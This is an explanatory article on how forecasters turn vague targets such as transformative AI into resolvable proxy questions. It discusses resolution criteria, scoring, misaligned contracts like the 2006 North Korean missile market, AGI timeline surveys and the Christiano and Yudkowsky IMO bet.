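# Proxy questions: turning vague targets into forecasting questions that can be resolved

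## What a proxy question is and why forecasters use one

A proxy question is a concrete question that forecasters answer in place of a vaguer one about the target, the event or condition somebody actually wants to know about. It comes with written conditions for settling it, called resolution criteria. Operationalization is the work of turning the target into conditions that anyone can check. Proxy questions are part of judgmental forecasting, in which people assign probabilities to future events and are scored or paid once the outcome is known. The forecasting website Metaculus depends on such questions, as do Polymarket and Kalshi, exchanges where people bet on events.

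"When will AI be transformative?" is a good example of a question that needs a proxy. The usual definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (today Coefficient Giving), used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left "a great deal of room for judgment", Karnofsky added a longer version, under which AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of these descriptions:

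- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that later gets most of the credit for a change on that scale.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of world wages.
- It is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a change.

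The clause about jobs and wages depends on what systems could do, which no statistical office records. The clause about scientists can't be resolved until historians have assigned credit. Karnofsky called the longer version "far from precise" too.

Open Philanthropy also reported later that most people who encountered the short version misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. Dating transformative AI is difficult too. The forecast in the same note concerned the point at which AI makes a huge change more or less inevitable, which may come long before anyone feels the change, much as the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been assured by 1810. Two people could therefore agree on every fact of the next fifty years and still date transformative AI decades apart. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial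 Intelligence* (Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, 2019) likewise found it "far from obvious" what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would amount to.

### Why a forecast needs an outcome

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Anyone who wants to judge that forecast in 2036 will need a yes-or-no answer to whether transformative AI arrived. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines a scoring rule as a function that takes a prediction and an outcome and returns a number, so the forecast can't be scored without an outcome.

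The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, used this score in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, with more than 200 questions on matters such as oil prices and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) contrasted such questions with ordinary expert talk, in which "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81 and a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01. Experts whose predictions fail can also say that the event nearly happened, or that it will happen eventually. Anyone who predicts transformative AI without a date or a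 threshold can use the second excuse.

Forecasters use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question will yield an outcome. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* credit the test to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It asks, roughly, whether a clairvoyant who read the question could look into the future and tell you for certain if the criteria had been met. The idea originally comes from decision analysis, the formal study of how to make hard choices, where Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) calls it the "clarity test". Howard's clairvoyant can read every future newspaper and instrument but, in a later refinement, has no judgment. Such a clairvoyant could report world output in 2040 to the dollar but would still have to ask what "comparable to the industrial revolution" meant.

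Many natural questions can't be clearly resolved. Metaculus gives the example "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", which fails because there is no settled way to tell one kind of AI goal from another. "Will the US decline as a world power?" has the same problem, so the guidelines suggest asking about things a clairvoyant could look up, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050.

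### Rigour against relevance

Proxy questions generally lose some of the meaning of the questions they replace. Falling to second place in a GDP table, for example, is not the same as declining as a world power. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Rigorous questions can be settled beyond dispute within a set time. Relevant questions bear on what worries policymakers, such as the stability of the eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions. A tournament can ask about Spanish bond yields, but critics can object that bond yields reveal little about whether the eurozone will survive. Tetlock granted that critics could compare the approach to the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. In a later class of the same course, published by Edge (2015), he called the questions that tournaments can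 settle "micro" and the ones people want answered "macro".

A rewrite published by The Unjournal, a group that organizes public evaluations of research, shows how much relevance a question can lose when it is made more precise. *'Operationalizable' questions* starts with a question from a list of research topics, which asks whether advances in AI could lead to very bad outcomes, such as suffering on a massive scale, and whether AI is the most likely source of such risks. It rates this question 3 out of 10 for how operationalized it is, because "could" might mean a 10% chance or merely that someone can imagine it. The replacement asks for the risk that at least a tenth of humanity dies within some five-year period before 2100. A clairvoyant could answer that, but it asks about death instead of suffering and doesn't mention AI. Only a follow-up question mentions AI, asking how the risk varies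 with spending on computing power for it.

Rigorous questions are getting easier to produce. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues built an AI system that writes forecasting questions (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). They estimated that about 96% of its questions were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than Metaculus achieves. That figure measures only clarity, so a system that asked only about bond yields could score 100%.

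Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people wanted to know how many infections there would be. They could count confirmed cases, but that number also depends on how much testing a country does. Other proxies were closer to the target but had their own problems. A question on excess deaths avoids the testing problem, but forecasters must also estimate whether lockdowns reduce deaths from car crashes and influenza. A question on the share of people with antibodies depends on sampling and test accuracy, and nobody may carry out the survey in time. Confirmed cases were often the sensible choice, provided the reader remembered that they left out undetected infections.

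### Three faults of a question

Juan Gil wrote *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021) while he was an intern at the research group Rethink Priorities. The paper sorts flawed questions into three overlapping kinds: ambiguous, misaligned and uncompelling.

An ambiguous question leaves people unsure how to resolve it. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, some restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the deadline neared, nobody was sure what "regularly" or "restaurant" covered, or whether a company's test kitchen counted, since it had at first given the food away. The two sides needed an arbiter, and even the arbiter wasn't sure the decision was correct. When a question is this ambiguous, forecasters end up predicting the arbiter's decision instead of the event, and the person who asked can't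 tell what the forecasts were about.

A misaligned question may be perfectly clear, but it is resolved by something other than what the asker cares about. Gil describes this as a gap between the letter of the question and its spirit. Nearly every proxy has some gap, and the problem grows with its size. Resolving an election question by credible media reports is fine, because the reports almost always match the actual results. The size of the gap is hard to judge in advance, especially over long periods in which a reporting organization may change its methods or leadership.

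Too few people answer an uncompelling question. This matters most on sites like Metaculus, where interest in the subject provides much of the motivation that money provides on an exchange.

Gil also noticed that removing ambiguity can worsen misalignment. Forecasters normally want wording so tight that it leaves the arbiter no discretion. But if that wording turns out to miss the point, a trusted arbiter could have resolved a looser question as it was intended.

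### The North Korean missile contract

Gil's example of a clear but misaligned question dates from 2006. TradeSports, a Dublin betting exchange with the same owner as the better-known Intrade, sold a contract that paid $100 if North Korea launched a test missile that left its airspace by 31 July, and nothing otherwise. Under the rules, only the US Department of Defense could confirm that this had happened.

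On 4 July, American time, North Korea fired seven missiles. One flew 442 kilometres into the Sea of Japan, according to a magazine report quoted by the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle. The Defense Department acknowledged the launches and said the missiles had landed in that sea. But in *From a reader*, a letter published by National Review, a trader complained that the department would not state explicitly that any had left North Korean airspace, which ended 12 nautical miles from the coast. TradeSports, whose contract depended on that detail, asked repeatedly and learned that the department considered it a matter of national security. On 17 July the exchange ruled out using any other source, and it eventually settled the contract at zero.

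A clairvoyant could have answered this question without asking for clarification, because its criteria named an event, a deadline and a source. Under those criteria, the answer was no.

Gil argues that whom such a gap harms depends on whether forecasters anticipate it. Suppose traders put the chance of a launch at 60% and, having read the rules closely, expect the department to confirm only half of all launches. They will price the contract at about $30, and an asker who reads that as a 30% chance of a launch will be badly misled. If the same traders never think about confirmation, they will price the contract at about $60. The asker then gets a sound forecast of a launch, but the traders who bought lose their money if a launch happens and the department doesn't confirm it. Gil thinks the 2006 case was mostly of the second kind.

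That seems right only for the weeks before 4 July. The contract went on trading afterwards, and the letter to National Review gives a last price of 33.5. Everyone knew by then that the missiles had flown, so the price could only reflect the odds of a payout under the rules. skirchner (2006), in *When a Nork Missile Launch is Not a Nork Missile Launch*, made this point within a week of the launches, and added that people were betting against the contract in larger volumes than earlier buyers closing their positions would explain. Some of them presumably thought they knew what the department would do. In *A Predictions Markets Mess*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2006) wrote that markets on these terms predict only whether the Defense Department will acknowledge a launch. Once traders have been caught out by a gap between the event and the resolution rules, they price it in, and the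 price becomes a worse forecast of the event the asker cares about.

One reader replied to Fortnow that the problem was naming a single source in advance, and that the exchange should be able to use any good evidence. Later exchanges have moved toward this. Struct's *North Korea missile test in March* includes a contract on a missile test in March 2025 that could be settled using government statements, United Nations reports or reputable international media. It had no airspace condition. Its terms leave more to the judgment of whoever decides which media are reputable.

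Twenty years later, Fortnow retold the missile story in Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026) and named a contract that would avoid the problem. It would pay out if, by a given date, someone had factored one of the published RSA numbers, which are large test numbers from cryptography. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying. Fortnow expected some buyers to be betting on quantum computers. For them the contract is still a proxy, because ordinary computers can also factor such numbers and it would pay out either way.

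### How the platforms differ

The same wording can carry different risks on different sites, depending on what forecasters stand to win and who has the last word.

| Platform | What a good forecaster wins | Who settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Points and rankings, with cash in some tournaments | Metaculus administrators |
| Good Judgment | Reputation and rankings | Good Judgment's staff |
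| Manifold | Play money | Usually the user who wrote the question |
| Polymarket | Cryptocurrency | In a dispute, holders of a crypto token, by vote |
| Kalshi | US dollars | The exchange itself |

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities directly and combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its much-quoted dates for artificial general intelligence come from this method. On Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts, and the price serves as the forecast. Good Judgment grew out of the team that won the IARPA tournament. That team paid all its forecasters the same regardless of accuracy, and Tetlock said they competed for reputation and status.

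Money gets people to study dull subjects, but it also gives them a reason to tamper with the proxy. Gil recounts a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The exchange compared the account's total at the start and the end, so deleting tweets lowered the count. During a live stream, someone tipped the rapper a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets. He did, and at least one trader made $30,000 while another lost $15,000.

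Who resolves a question matters most when its wording and its intended meaning lead to different answers. Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text where it can. If the text proves unworkable, it can annul the question, and then nobody receives a score. A Manifold user who wrote a question knows what it was meant to capture and can favour that meaning when resolving it. Two sites may therefore resolve what looks like the same question differently, as a trader who commented on Fortnow's 2006 post had found. The trader had bet at TradeSports that Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, would be indicted, and had placed what seemed to be the opposite bet at a bookmaker called Sportsbook. The Sportsbook bet was actually on whether Rove would resign or be fired by 15 November 2005. Rove was still in the job when that date passed, but Sportsbook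 withheld payment because he was "still under investigation", a condition that appeared nowhere in the wager.

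## Choosing proxies for a vague target

A proxy should suit the decision the forecast will inform, because two people with the same target may need different questions. A foundation that has to decide by 2028 how quickly to spend its money on AI safety needs early signs that transformative AI is coming. A finance ministry worried about income tax revenue can ignore most of what happens in AI laboratories and ask about wages.

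Next, the asker splits the target into parts and lists candidate questions for each. Transformative AI, for example, can be divided into what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, and how they affect the economy. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute wrote questions for a project on human extinction from AI. The project's writers started with loose ideas from experts and drafted several versions of a question for each. They compared the versions on how much of the idea each one captured, which cases would make it resolve the wrong way, how practical it would be to resolve, and how much mental effort it would take to forecast. They also moved thresholds when an answer looked too certain in advance.

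Finally, the asker drops every candidate whose answer wouldn't change their view of the target. Plenty of precise and popular questions fail this test.

### Four kinds of proxy for transformative AI

| Kind of proxy | How early it resolves | How cleanly | How close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Within months or a few years | Very cleanly, from a published leaderboard | Far: a test score is not a change in the world |
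| Task demonstrations | Within a few years | Often needs someone to judge what counts | Closer, if the task is real work |
| Employment | After firms have adopted AI | Official statistics give the number but not the cause | Close to the part about jobs and wages |
| Economic growth | Last | Official statistics, with later revisions | Closest to a change like the industrial revolution |

Good Judgment Open, Good Judgment's public website, ran a typical benchmark question about the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest in which AI systems attempt puzzles that have all been solved by humans. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) offered eight ranges for the winner's score and named the contest's leaderboard as the source. The winner scored between 20% and 30%, and the crowd had given that range a 54% chance.

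That question leaves almost no room for ambiguity, but it is also very narrow. It describes the contest as an "artificial general intelligence competition", yet only the first-prize winner's score counted. A stronger system that never entered, or that the organizers disqualified, would not have affected the answer, so the result didn't necessarily show the state of the art in AI.

Benchmarks also stop being useful proxies as models improve. Benaich (2026) observed in *The State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, that models now approach the maximum score within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. It soon becomes obvious whether AI will reach 90% on such a test, so a question about it provides no information.

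People may still disagree about the target even when they have a good measurement. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reported significant disagreement about what high AI scores on tests of AI research would mean for society. In a pilot survey, METR, which evaluates AI models, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical results.

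Task demonstrations are closer to the target but harder to judge. In 2025 Benaich's report predicted that AI agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery" from hypothesis to paper, which is close to Karnofsky's clause about scientists. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded that prediction a partial success because several groups had reported discoveries, but people did not broadly agree on how significant they were.

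A statistical office can settle a question about employment, but jobs also disappear in ordinary recessions. Employment could also barely move even if Karnofsky's clause about jobs were true, for instance because the law requires a human to sign off. Growth has the opposite weakness to benchmarks. If world output began to grow several times faster than it ever has, few people would deny that something transformative had happened, but that evidence would come far too late for the foundation deciding in 2028.

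### What an answer is worth

A simple formula shows how much a proxy can contribute. Let T be the target coming true and Q the proxy resolving yes. Then:

P(T) = P(T|Q)P(Q) + P(T|not Q)P(not Q)

P(T|Q) is the probability of the target if the proxy resolves yes, and P(T|not Q) is its probability if the proxy resolves no. A forecasting platform can supply P(Q). The numbers below are invented.

| Proxy | P(Q) | P(T) if yes | P(T) if no | P(T) now | Expected variance of T once the answer is known |
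|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.2375 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.95 | about 0.394 | 0.4 | about 0.237 |

The variance of an event with probability p is p(1 − p), so T's variance starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This is also the expected Brier score of a 40% forecast if 40% is the right probability. If Proxy A resolves yes, the variance becomes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and if it resolves no, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 0.15. Learning A's answer removes more than a third of the uncertainty on average, while learning B's removes about 1%. Nobody could see this difference from P(Q), since it is 50% for both proxies and both are consistent with a 40% chance of T.

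Proxy C is the kind of dramatic warning sign that people tend to suggest first. If it happened, it would nearly settle the question, but it almost certainly won't happen, and the asker would learn almost nothing from its absence. In expectation, it is hardly more informative than B.

The weak point of the method is that P(T|Q) and P(T|not Q) are judgments, and no platform scores them when T is vague. *Metaculus introduces new conditional pair forecast questions* describes how Metaculus collects forecasts of this general form. Users predict one question twice, once supposing that another resolves yes and once supposing that it resolves no. But both questions need resolution criteria, and a vague target has none. Suppose two people use the same proxy, one with A's conditional probabilities and the other with B's. They can agree that the proxy has a 50% chance of resolving yes, but if it does,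 one will give T a probability of 70% and the other 45%.

### Clusters of questions

Since one proxy rarely captures much of a target, Tetlock proposed asking many at once. To judge whether China is becoming more aggressive, he suggested asking about interference with American warships in the western Pacific, clashes with Japan over disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, drone sales and defence spending. No single answer would reveal China's intentions, but together the answers might shift the debate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* cites a later version of the idea by Tetlock and Peter Scoblic, who wanted to use such clusters of questions to spot early which of several imagined futures was emerging.

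Tetlock would weigh the answers by likelihood ratios. The asker estimates how probable an indicator is under each of two rival views, then divides the first probability by the second to get the factor by which a yes should multiply the odds on the first view. In the invented example, Proxy A has an 87.5% chance of resolving yes if T is true and a 25% chance if it isn't, so the ratio is 3.5. A yes therefore raises the odds on T from 2:3 to 7:3, which is the 70% in the table.

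Ideally, the two sides of a public dispute would write the questions and say in advance how much each answer would change their minds. Each side might write ten or twenty questions, and to win, a side would have to forecast both its own questions and its opponent's more accurately than the opponent did. Tetlock doubted that famous commentators would agree to this. Their followers already expect them to win, so they would gain nothing even by winning.

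The political scientist Margaret Levi, who attended the class, objected that China might have a separate reason for each of these actions, so together they wouldn't show that it had become more aggressive. Tetlock accepted this and replied that the cluster only shifts the probabilities. His answer is fair if the questions carry separate information. If two proxies both have a ratio of 3.5 and the asker treats them as independent, two yeses raise the probability of T from 40% to 89%. But if the second merely repeats the first, as emergency military spending might after a naval clash, the probability should still be about 70%. An asker who treats a long list of correlated questions as independent can become very confident because of one piece of news.

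### Foretell's indices

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used a simplified version of clustering in Foretell, a forecasting site with about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) started from three scenarios for technology and security in 2025. They broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tension between the United States and China, and chose measurable quantities to represent each predictor.

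For each metric, they compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of the historical trend. They divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, so that the same difference counted for more in a stable series than in an erratic one. The crowd expected trade between the two countries to reach $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below trend. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the "trend departure" was 0.9 towards greater tension. Visas for Chinese nationals of exceptional ability scored 1.1, unfavourable American opinion of China 0.5, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace 0. The index of tension was the average of the four, 0.6.

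Page and colleagues showed that the weights in such an index are arbitrary. Giving trade half the weight and the incursions a tenth raised the index modestly, to 0.8. The choice of weights matters much more when predictors are combined to compare scenarios. They looked at which direction each predictor pointed and tentatively found that the two scenarios with rising tension and rising Pentagon investment in AI were the most likely. By far the largest departure, at 5.2, was an expected jump in remote software jobs, which pointed to the third scenario, in which tension falls and a global remote workforce helps AI companies flourish. A plain average of the published predictors, counted for or against each scenario, would have put that scenario first. Page and colleagues declined to average at this level because they thought it would magnify errors in selecting and weighting the predictors.

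The crowd did fairly well. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* covers the first 16 metrics to resolve. The crowd's average error was 0.34, against about 0.55 for the trend projections on the same scale. The crowd was closer on eight metrics, further away on three and roughly level on five. But it wrongly expected Pentagon spending on AI contracts and grants to come in above trend. Spending came in below trend, and the 2020 finding had relied on that forecast. Some questions also stayed open during the period they covered, which may have helped the forecasters. Accurate forecasts of trade and visas also can't show that those metrics are a good measure of tension.

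A second trial concerned the future of relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 people with a stake in the matter, separated those who expected relations to improve from those who didn't, and compared their forecasts with those of nearly 400 Foretell users. The two groups differed most clearly on public confidence in the military, the revenue of big technology companies and the value of those companies' defence contracts. The crowd sided with the pessimists on all three. The optimists and pessimists also disagreed about what a stronger American technology sector would do to the relationship. Nearly half of the optimists thought it would help, but none of the pessimists did. Crowd forecasts can help people who disagree about how much big tech will earn, but they can do little to settle what those earnings would mean, because that is a dispute about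 P(T|Q).

### Conditional trees

Foretell's staff chose the metrics and then learned what the crowd thought of them, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how useful a question was before anyone put it on a platform. Between May 2022 and October 2023, it interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate, and said what their new estimate would be after each one. The Institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.

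The Institute calls the results conditional trees, and its writers turned them into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each question was to resolve yes and how either answer would change their view of extinction. The Institute used these estimates, which are the same inputs as in the formula above, to calculate the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer to each question should remove on average.

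McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with 10 popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among those resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

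The raw scores behind these ratios are small. Even the best new question, about whether AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual, removed only 6.34% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The best platform question removed 0.28%, and one on whether machines match human intelligence removed 0.14%. The comparison is also a little unfair to the platforms, because their users often pick questions that matter in themselves and aren't looking for signs of extinction.

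The scores also warrant caution because eight people did the rating, many of the forecasts took under a minute, and the scores record what forecasters expect to change their minds. Nobody can check those expectations until questions begin to resolve in 2030. Superforecasters also seemed to prefer questions about concrete harm, whereas experts gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions. A question that is a good proxy for one asker may therefore be a poor one for another with the same target.

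The method also takes a lot of resources, and the Institute suggests writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Adding questions leaves fewer forecasters for each one. Gil warned that people may skip many of the questions in a large set, especially those not obviously connected to the subject they care about. Even the single question on the ARC Prize drew only 17 forecasters, while Good Judgment Open's older questions had averaged 154. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series is correspondingly short, covering extinction itself, four of the most informative indicators, and the link between extinction and each indicator.

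### How much the definition matters

The wording of the milestone can move a forecast by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a panel survey from April and May 2026. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
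- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which each group thought 80% likely. Treated as one person's forecast, the experts' medians imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

In the same survey, the same experts gave a median of 2030 for an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The two medians are twenty years apart, even though a newspaper could call either milestone "human-level AI".

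Even this careful definition leaves some ambiguity. A footnote to the published results describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which differs from the 90th-percentile standard. The question also resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that AGI exists, so panellists were predicting one another's opinions. Tetlock had discussed using expert panels to resolve questions that contain a phrase like "more aggressive" without defining it. The method takes some care. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes that the Institute had revised an earlier report on the panel after an error involving a question framed this way.

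In October 2026, Benaich's State of AI Report (2026) made nine predictions for the following year and promised that each would have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The last reads, in full, "AGI 2027", which has only a deadline. The report grades its own predictions, and thresholds have kept that grading honest before. It had predicted that AI agents would account for more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and marked the prediction a miss when nobody could establish that figure. "AGI 2027" has no similar threshold to grade it against. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on whether anyone can grade the prediction, points out that a strict definition of AGI pushes the date back and a loose one lets people say that AGI is already here. Lee allows that leaving the term undefined might therefore be the honest course, but the date's dependence on the definition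 is a reason to publish several definitions with a date for each.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes partly from the missing definition and partly from the forecasters being different people with different habits. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. The 2026 panel may also have underestimated progress. Its experts expected that by the end of the year AI would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success, but before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

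## Writing resolution criteria and settling the question

Once the asker has chosen a proxy, someone has to write resolution criteria that forecasters and the person settling the question will read the same way. The writer defines the terms, sets a threshold and a deadline, names a source of evidence, covers edge cases, provides a fallback if the source fails, and says who makes the final decision. As with legal contracts, trouble usually comes from events nobody anticipated.

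### Terms, threshold and deadline

Everyday words become hard to apply once money depends on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, an early 2026 column on prediction markets, describes how Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. Zelensky had vowed not to wear one until the war ended, then began appearing in jackets that some news organizations called suits and others didn't. The people voting on the outcome switched sides several times before settling on No.

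Definitions help only if they fit the case that comes up. Polymarket defined an invasion of Venezuela as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". In January 2026 American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the US government said it would run the country. Polymarket still resolved the question No, because the raid didn't seem aimed at holding territory. A question about Polymarket itself raised a similar problem. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders disagreed about whether the company's American exchange had gone "live" when it opened to a small group of testers.

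Thresholds can look more exact than they are. The score needed for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for high-school students, changes from year to year. It was 35 out of 42 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. The changing cutoff partly corrects for how hard the problems are for students, but some problems that students find hard are easy for machines.

The deadline matters for a similar reason. The problems become public soon after the exam, so an AI tested in December may have trained on the solutions. A deadline of "the end of 2025" allows systems built after the exam, unless the question explicitly excludes them.

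### Sources and fallbacks

The writer should say which version of the evidence counts. Kalshi promised to settle a market on the audience for the 2025 Oscars once a major news source published the figures. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes of the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first number to settle the market, so traders who had correctly predicted the final audience lost.

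A source may also stay silent, as the US Defense Department did about North Korea's missile. The criteria should specify whether the arbiter would then resolve the question as No, consult another source, or annul the question. Some fallbacks are clear but make the question less useful. For example, the criteria can specify that if a statistical agency changes its method, the last figure under the old method will stand. If the change comes years before the deadline, forecasters will be predicting an outdated number.

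### Tight rules or a trusted arbiter

David Manheim, who has argued for resolving forecasts by principles, sees this as a choice about when to decide the details. Question writers can put every detail into the rules in advance, or state a principle and set up a procedure for deciding the details later.

Manheim's example was an American gun bill, H.R. 2280. A question on whether Democrats will pass it with 51 votes in the Senate is very precise, but it gives the wrong answer if the same measure becomes law as part of another bill, or if the bill passes and the president vetoes it. He would rather ask whether a bill like H.R. 2280, limiting gun purchases on someone else's behalf, will be enacted. People could argue over what counts as "like", but those arguments would concern the cases the asker cares about.

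One forecaster replied that the uncertainty this creates would usually do more harm than good. They had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after it appeared to change the criteria of a market on a US election. They added that discretion might work in a small group of like-minded people, but that a large crowd won't even agree on which wordings are clear.

That last objection is the strongest, because Manheim's position depends on telling clear wording from ambiguous wording. He held that the writer's intent should decide ambiguous cases but shouldn't override clear wording. Under that rule, the North Korean missile contract would still have paid nothing. But when people dispute the wording, someone must first decide whether it is ambiguous, even under tight rules.

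At Kalshi, a staff member fills that role. On Polymarket, holders of a token called UMA vote on disputes by staking their tokens on an answer. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority, and the true answer is the most obvious one to settle on. If someone buys tokens to force through a false answer, other holders can profit by voting against it.

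This usually works, but it failed in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Traders holding Yes waited until Polymarket's employees were out of the office and few people were voting. An employee recommended No with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. The company then changed its recommendation to match the expected result, and Yes won with 99% of the vote. Astral Codex Ten considers this the only real breakdown among its cases and treats the others as honest disagreements about ambiguous rules.

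### The Christiano and Yudkowsky forecasts

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how AI progress would unfold, chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as a test of their views. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. To count, the AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition for AI systems.

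Christiano proposed how much the answer should shift belief between the two men's views. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would double the weight of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Without one, Christiano's view would gain by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. These factors are likelihood ratios, which Tetlock recommends for clusters of questions. Christiano later granted that neither man had thought carefully about the Olympiad, so it would also be reasonable not to update much either way.

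Christiano also said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) recounts. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, a failure should have lowered that probability only to about 24%. He gave an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four years, and planned a smaller update if one won gold without solving it.

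A Manifold market on the bet would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025 traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, until Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Another trader objected that the rule favoured Yes, because either man could settle it that way alone.

Before the contest Christiano published much fuller terms, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) called a thorough operationalization. They appear under Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and include these:

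- The AI has 4.5 hours for each day's three problems and must submit a single proof for each one it attempts.
- Only complete solutions count, with no partial credit.
- The software, the computers and the settings must all be in place before the exam.
- A company can't make a hundred full attempts and report the best, though it can divide its computing power among a hundred approaches.
- If nobody will say how long the system ran, and it seems to benefit from very large amounts of computing, Christiano will assume that it ran over time.
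- If the grading is seriously uncertain, he will resolve to his own probability that the answers would have earned gold.

Christiano wrote after several of the clauses that he doubted they would come up. He also admitted that he and Yudkowsky had never settled one basic point, the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano was predicting an AI built before that year's exam. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory because of an attempt late in the year, "we just weren't predicting the same event". He would have given Yudkowsky's looser version about 10%.

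### The 2025 Olympiad

On 12 July 2025 the Manifold market stood at 45%. A week later OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the gold threshold. Google DeepMind announced the same score the following Monday. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported that these were the first AI scores to reach gold level.

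The evidence behind the two scores differed. The contest's own graders marked DeepMind's result, and the IMO's president confirmed it. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to grade its proofs. OpenAI didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

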